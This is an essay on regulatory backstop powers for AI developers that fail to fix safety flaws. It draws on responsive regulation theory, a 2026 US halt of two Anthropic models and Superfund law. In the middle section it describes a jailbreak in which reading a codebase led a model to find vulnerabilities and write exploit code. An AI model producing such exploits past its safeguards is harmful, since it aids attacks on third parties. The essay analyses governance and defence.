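# Backstop and step-in powers for when AI developers fail to fix safety problems

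## What a regulatory backstop is and how it is built

A regulatory backstop is a power that a government agency, court or other supervisor can use only if the party with the first duty to fix a problem does not fix it. Suppose a company releases an AI model, and two weeks later a government testing institute finds that trivially rewording a request gets the model to give working help with an attack on a water utility. When the institute reports the flaw, the company agrees that it is real but schedules the repair for after its next product launch, and six weeks later the model still answers the same requests. A backstop would allow someone other than the company to order the repair or carry it out, whereas without one the government could only complain, perhaps collect a fine, and wait.

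The first duty to fix a safety problem is left with the company mostly because regulators cannot see enough to do the job themselves. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which shaped much later thinking on this subject, describes an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with notice. But being better able to police itself does not make a company more willing to, and the book is largely about that gap. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly assumes that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that do not match the public interest. Together, these assumptions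 are a reason to leave the repair with the developer at first, but not indefinitely.

### The parts of a backstop

A backstop has eight parts: a primary duty, a trigger, a cure period, a fallback body, a power, review, exit, and a rule about who pays.

The primary party holds the primary duty, which is to act first. In the example this is the developer, but it can also be a first-line regulator. The trigger is the fact or finding that allows anyone else to act. It may be something an outsider can check (the deadline has passed and the model still fails the same test) or a judgment (the agency considers the remaining risk unacceptable). A developer can game a fixed test, for instance by blocking the exact prompts in it, but has more room to dispute a judgment in court.

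The cure period is the time the primary party has to fix the problem before the trigger takes effect. Australian nursing-home inspectors, whom Braithwaite studied, negotiated "Agreed Action Plans" with each home and returned over the next month or two to check on progress. That pace suits poor record-keeping in a nursing home, but it works less well for a flaw in a model with millions of users, because anyone who learns of the flaw can exploit it the same day. A law for AI may therefore need a cure period of days, or a temporary restriction while the developer fixes the problem.

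The fallback body is the agency, court or supervisor that acts when a developer fails to fix a safety problem. Its powers are the actions it may then take, such as ordering a repair, restricting access to the model, sending in its own engineers or removing managers. To repair a model itself, an agency needs not only legal power but also the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), computers to run it on, and people who understand it.

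Review lets a court or tribunal reverse the regulator's action. Review before the action takes effect protects the company better but leaves the flaw unfixed for longer. There is a strong case for review at some stage, because a powerful AI regulator could abuse its position. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists ways this could happen, including demanding backdoors and retaliating against laboratories that fall out of political favour.

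The exit condition determines when the power ends. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* describes an approach in which inspectors return to gentler methods once a reluctant business begins to comply. A company that can see how to end the intervention has a reason to cooperate, which matters a good deal when the fallback body does not know the system. The company, the whole industry through a levy, or taxpayers can pay for the intervention, and the choice changes what the company does long before anyone sends a bill.

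### Orders, step-ins and replacement regulators

Backstops come in three forms, which differ in who ends up doing the work.

The fallback body may order the company to fix the problem by a deadline, with a penalty for missing it. The company's own engineers still make the repair. Such an order is enough when the company can fix the problem but has chosen not to.

In a step-in, the fallback body does the work or takes control itself. Under Superfund, the American law on hazardous waste sites, the government can clean up a site and charge the polluter. A step-in also covers cases where a company cannot comply because it is bankrupt or the people who understood the system have left. For an AI model, a step-in might mean government engineers installing a filter or an appointed manager running the developer's safety team.

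The fallback body may instead replace a failing first-line regulator, in which case the company may have done nothing wrong. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) develops a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for governments to license private regulators to oversee AI companies. If one of those regulators is too lenient with its clients, someone has to take over its job. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 American bill, assigns duties in a similar order, with private auditors first and the Commerce Department last.

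Licensing differs from all of these because the government acts first: the developer may not release a model, or in some versions train it, until an agency agrees. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discusses licensing alongside enforcement powers for a supervisory authority, and a country could have both. A fine punishes the company but leaves the flaw in place, and a rich enough company can pay and carry on. A fine that grows daily until the repair is done works more like an order. A regulator can have many powers and still be unable to require a repair. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of the market for AI models, the regulator can request voluntary pledges, publish an advisory, require disclosure, commission an audit, impose a financial penalty or open an emergency investigation, but none of these powers makes anyone fix the model.

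### Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid

The main theory of how a fallback power affects the party that must act first is responsive regulation, set out by Ayres and Braithwaite. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing managers of coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He found that they sometimes did costly things because the law required them, even when the risk of punishment was close to zero, and at other times did whatever was most profitable. He concluded that scholars of regulation, who at the time mostly held that companies obey only under threat of punishment, and regulators, who mostly held that persuasion works, were each right some of the time. When managers are pursuing profit, they exploit a regulator who only persuades. Starting with punishment insults them when they are willing to obey the law, and they stop cooperating.

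They took their answer from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. When the game repeats, a player often does well with a strategy called tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first, retaliating if the other side cheats, and forgiving as soon as it stops.

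Ayres and Braithwaite replaced the single act of retaliation with a series of steps, which they drew as a pyramid. Most enforcement takes place at the base, through persuasion. The steps above it are a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence or closure of the plant, and finally permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up a step only when the one below has failed. They drew a second pyramid for whole industries, which rises from self-regulation through "enforced self-regulation" to detailed government rules, first with discretionary punishment and then with automatic punishment.

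Enforced self-regulation is structured much like a backstop. Each company writes safety rules for its own circumstances, and an agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. An internal compliance group does most of the checking, and its director must report to the agency whenever management overrules the group, or face criminal liability. If the company breaks its approved rules, the state enforces them. Ayres and Braithwaite also consider a softer version, with "backstop" rules that apply to any company that has not written its own. An agency can make these default rules deliberately unpleasant to give companies a reason to write something better.

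The severe power at the tip is meant to make it cheaper for companies to cooperate at the base. A company that refuses to comply expects each step to be worse than the last, so it saves money by giving way early. On this theory, the regulator with the harshest final power should rarely need to use it. There is some evidence of this pattern. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies found a cluster with enormous powers, including a central bank that could take over commercial banks, and these agencies hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns". But the data could not show whether they achieved more than other agencies, and an agency may leave its powers unused because companies obey or because it has given up. Braithwaite offered the idea tentatively in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory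 Theory* later rejected it as a general rule of social life, on the ground that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds about twice as often as armed struggle. That evidence has little to do with company regulation, so I would not give it much weight here.

 

### A worked example

The figures that follow are illustrative. Say that the repair costs the developer c = $40 million and that a step-in would cost it L = $500 million in lost sales, legal fees and the bill for the government's work. Let p be the developer's own estimate of the chance that a step-in follows if it does nothing. Doing nothing then costs pL on average, and a developer that cares only about money makes the repair if

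pL > c, that is, if p > c/L = 40/500 = 8%.

The cost of the repair depends partly on what the agency demands. If it requires a more thorough fix that costs $80 million, the threshold doubles to 16%. Ayres and Braithwaite report a general result from Viscusi and Zeckhauser that, past some point, a stricter standard lowers overall safety because more companies decide to risk the penalty.

If the government pays for its own repair, and that bill made up $100 million of the $500 million, L falls to $400 million and the threshold rises to 10%. The change is small because most of the threatened loss is lost sales. It is much larger if government engineers can patch the model without taking it offline. The developer might then lose only $50 million apart from the $100 million bill, so removing the bill raises the threshold from about 27% (40/150) to 80% (40/50). A developer that would lose less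 than $40 million apart from the bill should always wait for the free repair.

Profitable delay has a similar effect. Suppose the repair means withdrawing a popular feature that would bring in another $60 million if kept until the fallback body acts. Fixing the flaw at once now costs the developer $100 million, so the threshold is 100/500, or 20%. A guaranteed $60 million penalty for the same delay would bring it back to 8%. No step-in can happen during the cure period, so even a developer that fully intends to comply does best to finish on the last day, unless delay itself costs it money. Ayres and Braithwaite saw the same problem in work by Langbein and Kerwin on companies that put off compliance to bargain for better terms, and proposed that penalties and inspections increase while the company holds out.

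### Threats that nobody believes

The developer's decision depends on p, its estimate of the chance that the agency will use its power, and p tends to fall as the power gets harsher. If the agency can only shut the developer down, at a cost to the developer of $5 billion, the $40 million repair is worthwhile when p is above 0.8%. But if hospitals and thousands of businesses rely on the model, the developer may put the chance of a shutdown at 0.5%. Its expected loss is then $25 million, less than the cost of the repair. A restriction that would cost the developer $200 million and that it thinks is 50% likely carries an expected loss of $100 million, so the developer would fix the flaw.

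Ayres and Braithwaite made this objection themselves. Their example is a broadcasting regulator whose only real sanction is to take a television station off the air, which no government will do for an ordinary offence. They also describe a regulator with two sanctions for five offences of rising seriousness. Both sanctions are too harsh for the two mildest offences, so those go unpunished, and too lenient for the worst, so a company willing to risk punishment can gain by committing it. An AI regulator with nothing between a warning letter and a shutdown has much the same problem. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* therefore recommends gradual, predictable escalation over cliff-edge triggers.

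A regulator with weak penalties can bluff. According to a study by Keith Hawkins that Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, British water-pollution inspectors could threaten only tiny fines, so they played up the humiliation of appearing in court and acted as if compliance were inevitable. Bluffing works until a company decides to test it in court, which frontier developers can afford to do.

### Applying the theory to AI

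Lobel (2025), in *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, applies the idea of a range of tools to AI and argues that the choice between softer and harder regulation is neither binary nor fixed. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes possible middle steps in more detail. He draws on bank supervision, in which officials can read internal documents, interview staff and use their judgment in deciding what to do next. An AI supervisor would begin with informal guidance and could then delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

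Continuous supervision helps a backstop largely by supplying information. A fallback body cannot act unless it knows that its trigger has been met, and a supervisor with access to the developer's internal records is more likely to know that a repair is behind schedule. The staffing seems manageable while there are few companies to watch. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills, counts three to six American companies at the frontier and notes that in 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

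Strictly speaking, Wills proposes more than a backstop, because his scheme involves the government from the start. It bans certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. It also gives officials wide discretion, and he concedes that they may use it arbitrarily or become too deferential to companies that can offer them much higher salaries. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, thinks that regulation will end in capture unless a third party is involved, which is a reason to let outside groups see when a trigger has been met and ask why nobody has acted.

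Middle steps also take time. Five steps of a month each would leave the water-utility flaw open for five months. Braithwaite treats starting at the bottom as a presumption, which leaves room to start higher when the danger is urgent. Governments can do so with an emergency order, which suspends or restricts a model at once. Such an order is fast because it cuts the cure period to almost nothing and often leaves review until afterwards. Preventing misuse of the order then depends mostly on how its trigger is worded.

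## The United States government's halt to two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the United States Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models, and within hours the company had disabled both for everyone. Congress had never passed a law on emergency orders for AI, so the department used its powers over exports. Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had changed the models' safeguards and made several promises to the government.

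### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the halt, President Trump had signed an order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that seemed to rule out such a halt. It gives agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Trump had dropped a plan for a 90-day window after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones.

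The order provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a licensing requirement. This is narrower than the bar on mandatory licensing that White House officials later described. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the order ends by denying anyone a right to enforce it in court. Anthropic therefore could not have relied on the order to resist an export control.

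### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It released Fable 5 to the public with several layers of protection, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with an attack. These protections were the main barrier between ordinary users and Mythos 5's abilities, so a way around them was bound to worry officials.

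Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a technique that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

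Officials spent much of Friday 12 June on the phone with Anthropic. According to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before it could give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply that evening only by cutting off everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

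The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had refused to act. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks, a former White House AI czar, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration issued the order reluctantly. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says that Anthropic at first dismissed the issue as not real, while a source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve anything. Both sides could be partly right, since a company that thinks a flaw is trivial may be willing to patch it but not to withdraw its main product in the meantime. How closely the order resembled a backstop depends partly on which account is right.

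### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more innocent requests during routine coding.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The less protected model therefore returned first, though only to users the government had vetted. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day.

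The second letter was conditional on commitments Anthropic had made to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, without setting criteria for doing so. Anthropic's public promises went well beyond the flaw and included early government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. The order of 2 June had offered early access as a voluntary arrangement.

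### The request to OpenAI

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that such a process should not become the long-term default.

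The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group, then examined the model while OpenAI kept experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for that Thursday. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had approved the launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that no permission "is required or granted". The official may be legally right, since the government had issued no order. But OpenAI had just seen the government halt two of its main competitor's models in an afternoon, which must have made the request harder to decline, even if OpenAI had been working with officials since before the Anthropic order, as Axios' source said.

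The GPT-5.6 request worked more like a licence. It was not a backstop, because nobody had publicly identified a flaw that OpenAI was failing to fix.

### What the law allowed

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department that a company immediately needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

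Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using the second power to restrict every foreign person in the world.

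It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Between 2009 and 2014 the department issued three opinions saying that remote use of cloud software generally does not. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the department would most likely answer that access leaks the technology through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own system on the replies. The essay calls this argument weak because engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), however, argues in *A Kill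 Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal framework is at least plausible on its face, partly because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon.

State law offered no better option. The only relevant state law in force in June was California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. Amazon's finding probably did not count as a critical safety incident, because the statute mostly limits that term to events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm.

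New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, after Fable had returned. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might notice an overdue repair, which would help a fallback body if there were one. But none of these provisions lets an official suspend a model or compel a repair, and a $1 million fine would give a developer little incentive to make the $40 million repair in the earlier example.

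### The order compared with a designed backstop

The June order had a fallback body and a very strong power, but lacked most of the other things a backstop needs. No law gave Anthropic a specific duty to repair a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), and no official had published a standard for when a jailbreak justified government action. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said assessment was CAISI's job and that no other agency needed to review the letter. How much testing CAISI had done by 12 June is unclear. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under an order to stop work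 for much of this period.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that a sensible trigger for intervention would not have caught this flaw. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published a contrary one, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The company has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. Officials could use such a scale as a trigger, though they would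 want to set the thresholds themselves because Anthropic and other companies are drafting it.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the models, which was far too little time to repair them. Officials had spoken with the company for hours before the letter, so it had some warning, but it says it received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specifics. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis for the concern and had a chance to remedy it. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) also asks what would end the restriction and who would decide. The closest thing to a public condition for lifting the controls was Sacks's remark that they should end once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

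Export law was poorly suited to the problem. It let the department control who received the model, but the department wanted a better filter and could not require one, so it made the product unsellable and negotiated. Rozenshtein noted that the ban on foreign staff could even have slowed the repair by excluding researchers needed to make it.

No court ruled on the halt. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority, and dropped the case once access returned. A suit by Anthropic would also have been difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the judicial-review chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials went beyond the statute.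 An emergency order can also do most of its damage before a court reviews it. According to Ball, developers recover a large share of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Anthropic lost 18 days of that period, and its customers also had losses.

Developers had doubted that anyone would use very harsh powers, but the episode made the threat credible. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". However, a developer cannot tell what it must do to avoid a halt. I expect this to produce general deference to officials more reliably than it produces prompt repairs.

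### The case for speed, and its critics

There is a reasonable case for the halt, which Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, summarizes as stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. Officials had a credible source's report that the safeguards on a very capable hacking tool had failed, and they could not establish in an afternoon whether the failure was narrow or an early sign of a broader one. Leaving the tool online would have given attackers more time to exploit a broad failure, while halting it over a narrow one would have meant lost business and some annoyed customers. Even Ball, one of the order's sharper critics, calls the underlying security concerns legitimate.

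This argument supports a halt of a few days much better than one of 18 days. Once Anthropic had shown that weaker models could do the same things, keeping Fable offline protected people only from whatever else the technique might unlock, and the government never said what that was. The halt also harmed security, because defenders use these models to find and fix flaws before attackers do.

Ball's main complaint is that the administration replaced the voluntary system with licensing in all but name, with requirements that nobody knew, including the officials applying them. He thinks officials will keep saying no if they have no standard for when a model is safe enough. The release of GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after its preview is some evidence against that prediction, although OpenAI still could not have said in advance what it needed to show.

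Others suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk after it resisted the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. A White House official told Axios that the disputes were unrelated. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that a California court has since found one of the Pentagon's designations to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court has upheld another. Neither ruling establishes why Lutnick acted in June, but published criteria and written reasons would have made the suspicion easier to test.

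The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes roughly that. Officials would publish criteria for restricting a model and make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending one. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, the company could appeal, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. This halt ended in less than 30 days, so the expiry date would not have shortened it. Requiring a written finding might have prevented it, but proof of ongoing harm seems too strict a requirement for an emergency power, which should let officials act before harm occurs. The essay also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can trigger enforcement. Outside testers may become reluctant too, and Amazon may hesitate to report another jailbreak in a product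 it has invested in.

### Whether halting a model restricts speech

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the order on different grounds. It argues that AI models are speech because they reflect their developers' choices and give users new means of expression. On this view, one official can silence many people by halting a single model. EFF, a digital-rights group, cites its 1990s challenge to export controls on encryption software, which helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code. If that protection covers models, an order to take one down looks like a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional.

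The usual reply is that code also does things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Officials could make the same argument about code that breaks into a computer. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that it was. EFF itself accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules, provided they are rational and even-handed.

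The argument that an order regulates what a model does, rather than what it says, is strongest when the order is narrow. A requirement to block one attack technique is aimed at conduct, though even Anthropic's new classifier blocks some harmless programming. The June order stopped Fable from doing anything, including drafting letters and explaining tax forms, which is much harder to defend as a limit on hacking. Where the government requires permission to speak, courts have generally looked for clear standards, a prompt decision, quick access to a judge and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Lutnick's letter would have been hard to defend on most of these points. An informal request such as the one to OpenAI is even harder to challenge than an order, because there is no order to bring before a judge.

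## Hazardous waste and oil spills: when the government does the repair itself

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could take Anthropic's models off the market, but it had no power to repair them. American officials have had the power to clean up hazardous waste themselves since 1980. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order a company to clean up a contaminated site, or do the work itself and bill the company. Most people call the law Superfund, after the trust fund it created.

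Congress passed the Superfund law after the discovery of badly polluted places such as Love Canal in New York. Many of these sites had no owner who could pay, or had taken waste from companies that kept no record of where it went. According to the EPA Alumni Association, Congress had two possible answers, a new liability scheme and a public works programme, and put both into the law.

### From finding a danger to sending the bill

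Under section 106 (*Abatement actions*), EPA can act once it determines that there "may be an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment because of an actual or threatened release. For example, it can act while the drums are leaking towards the well, before anyone has drunk the water. The word "may" makes this standard much easier to meet than the proof of ongoing harm that the Atlantic Council wants before officials suspend an AI model.

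EPA then has to compile a record and choose a cleanup method. For a long-term cleanup, it must publish its plan, take comments, offer a public meeting, answer significant objections and explain its choice. The company gets no trial-style hearing at this stage. Officials can enter the site, take samples and demand documents, including those about whether the company can afford the work.

EPA has four options, which the federal appeals court in Washington set out in *General Electric Company v. Jackson* (2010). It can negotiate a settlement, ask a judge to order the cleanup, order it on its own authority, or do the work with Superfund money and sue for the cost. The last is a step-in power and comes from section 104, titled *Response authorities* in the U.S. Code. Under that section, the government can act "at any time", even if the company has not failed first. Officials can leave the job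 to the company if they decide it will act "properly and promptly".

Superfund gives EPA broader powers than a backstop would, but EPA mostly uses it as one. Its "enforcement first" policy is to issue an order whenever settlement talks fail, and funding rules discourage it from starting the work itself. Outside emergencies and approved long-term cleanups, spending from the fund generally has to stop after $2 million or 12 months. EPA cannot begin a long-term cleanup until the state agrees to maintain the site afterwards and to pay 10% of the cost, or at least half if the state ran the site.

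The closest thing to a cure period is a formal negotiation, which EPA can choose to open. Companies then have 60 days to make an offer, and EPA generally waits 120 days before acting unless the threat to public health is serious. That would be too long for a flaw in a public AI model, but buried waste usually gets worse slowly.

Section 107 of the Superfund law makes a site's current owners and operators liable for cleanup costs, along with those who owned or ran it when the dumping took place, companies that arranged for their waste to go there, and transporters who chose the site. Liability is strict, so EPA need not show that anyone was careless. Courts have also read it as retroactive and as joint and several, so EPA can collect the whole bill from one company and leave that company to pursue the others. The main defences are an act of God, an act of war, and the conduct of an unrelated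 third party. These rules are harsh on a company that sent a few barrels to a badly run dump in 1965, and Congress has since exempted some minor contributors. But they let EPA start work without first settling who was at fault.

### What refusing an order can cost

Suppose EPA orders a company to carry out a $20 million cleanup and the company refuses. EPA does the work for the same price and sues two years after the refusal. If the company is liable, it owes the $20 million plus interest, however good its reasons were for refusing.

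If the company had no "sufficient cause" to refuse, the court may add punitive damages of one to three times what the fund spent, here $20 million to $60 million. In *United States v. Parsons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that these damages come on top of the cleanup cost, for a total of up to four times the cost, or $80 million. The court may also fine the company for each day of wilful refusal. The eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables* lists the maximum fine as $71,545 a day, or about $52 million over two years. The government can seek the cleanup cost, damages and fines together, as it did in *United States of America v. Dico, Inc* (2014) over toxic chemicals at a site in Iowa.

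| | Obey the order | Refuse, with good cause | Refuse, maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Punitive damages | none | none | $60 million |
| Daily fines for two years | none | none | $52 million |
| Total before interest and legal fees | $20 million | $20 million | $132 million |

The middle column shows why cost recovery is not enough to make a company act. If a liable company that refused only had to pay the same bill later, it would lose little by waiting. If money is worth 8% a year to this company, keeping $20 million for two more years is worth about $3.3 million, less the interest it will owe the government. The penalties add up to $112 million, so waiting is worthwhile only if the company thinks the chance of being charged them in full is below about 3%.

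The two penalties also make up for each other's weaknesses, because daily fines grow with the delay and punitive damages grow with the cost of the cleanup. On a $1 million site, two years of fines would be many times the cost of the cleanup. On a $1 billion site, they would be about 5% of it, and the punitive damages would be the main deterrent. The $1 million maximum for a first violation in New York's RAISE Act doesn't increase with either the delay or the cost of the repair.

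A company that thinks the order is wrong can more safely do the work than refuse, then ask for its reasonable costs back with interest within 60 days of finishing. It gets them if it proves that it was not liable. Even a liable company can recover the cost of any part of the cleanup that EPA chose arbitrarily. This refund makes the severe penalties easier to defend, since an innocent company does not have to risk them to get its money back, though it must first pay the $20 million.

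### General Electric's challenge

A company that receives a Superfund order cannot immediately challenge it in court. Section 113(h), in the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings*, bars federal courts from reviewing the order until the government sues to enforce it or to recover money, or until the company finishes the work and sues for a refund. The section makes a few other exceptions, including for some citizens' suits. Without the bar, a company could delay a cleanup for years by fighting the order in court.

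General Electric (GE) challenged this arrangement in 2000. Over the years it received at least 68 Superfund orders, and by the time of the appeal it was taking part in cleanups at 79 sites, including about 200 miles of the Hudson River. GE relied on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without due process of law. It argued that the law gave it a false choice between obeying, and spending heavily before any neutral person had heard its side, and refusing, and risking penalties so large that no sensible company would take the chance. A 1908 Supreme Court case, *Ex parte Young*, partly supported GE's argument by holding that penalties can be unconstitutional if they are enormous enough to frighten people out of going to court.

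The appeals court ruled unanimously for EPA in June 2010. It held that a company gets a hearing before it loses any money, because it can refuse the order and wait for EPA to sue. The court reasoned that the penalties still left the company a real choice, because a judge can impose them only after finding that the order was proper and that the company refused wilfully and without sufficient cause. Even then, the judge can decide to impose none. The judge also decides whether the company is liable without deferring to EPA, although the company has the burden of proof.

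GE also argued that an order harms a company as soon as EPA issues it, by lowering its share price, damaging its brand and raising its borrowing costs. The trial judge had agreed that companies could lose millions this way. The appeals court accepted that the losses might be real but held that the Constitution does not protect against them, because they come from the market's reaction and not from the loss of any legal right. It relied on a Supreme Court case about a man whose photograph police had put on a flyer of "active shoplifters". The Supreme Court had held that harm to his reputation alone did not entitle him to a hearing.

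The Supreme Court declined to take GE's appeal in June 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *General Electric Co. v. Jackson*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had backed GE, complains that businesses must now go through costly litigation to get a neutral hearing. That describes the law fairly, and the judges conceded that other safety statutes may offer more procedural protection, but they thought it was up to Congress to strike the balance.

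Neither an AI developer nor the government could count on the same reasoning for protection. The court's argument depends on a company being able to refuse an order and face penalties only if a judge imposes them. Anthropic had no such option in June, because wilfully breaking export controls is a crime. An order to withdraw a model also makes it illegal to sell, so a court might treat the lost sales differently from GE's share price. A Superfund refund covers the cost of the work, but a developer ordered to halt loses mostly revenue. The court left open whether an emergency would justify less process, which matters for AI because the FRONTIER Act has its own limits on court review.

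### How often companies do the work

Most companies that receive an order obey it. GE's expert looked at the 1,638 most recent recipients and found 75 cases of refusal, or 4.6%. GE argued that the low figure proved coercion. The court replied that companies may obey because they expect courts to uphold the orders, given the comment process that comes first. Both explanations fit the figure, and both may well be true.

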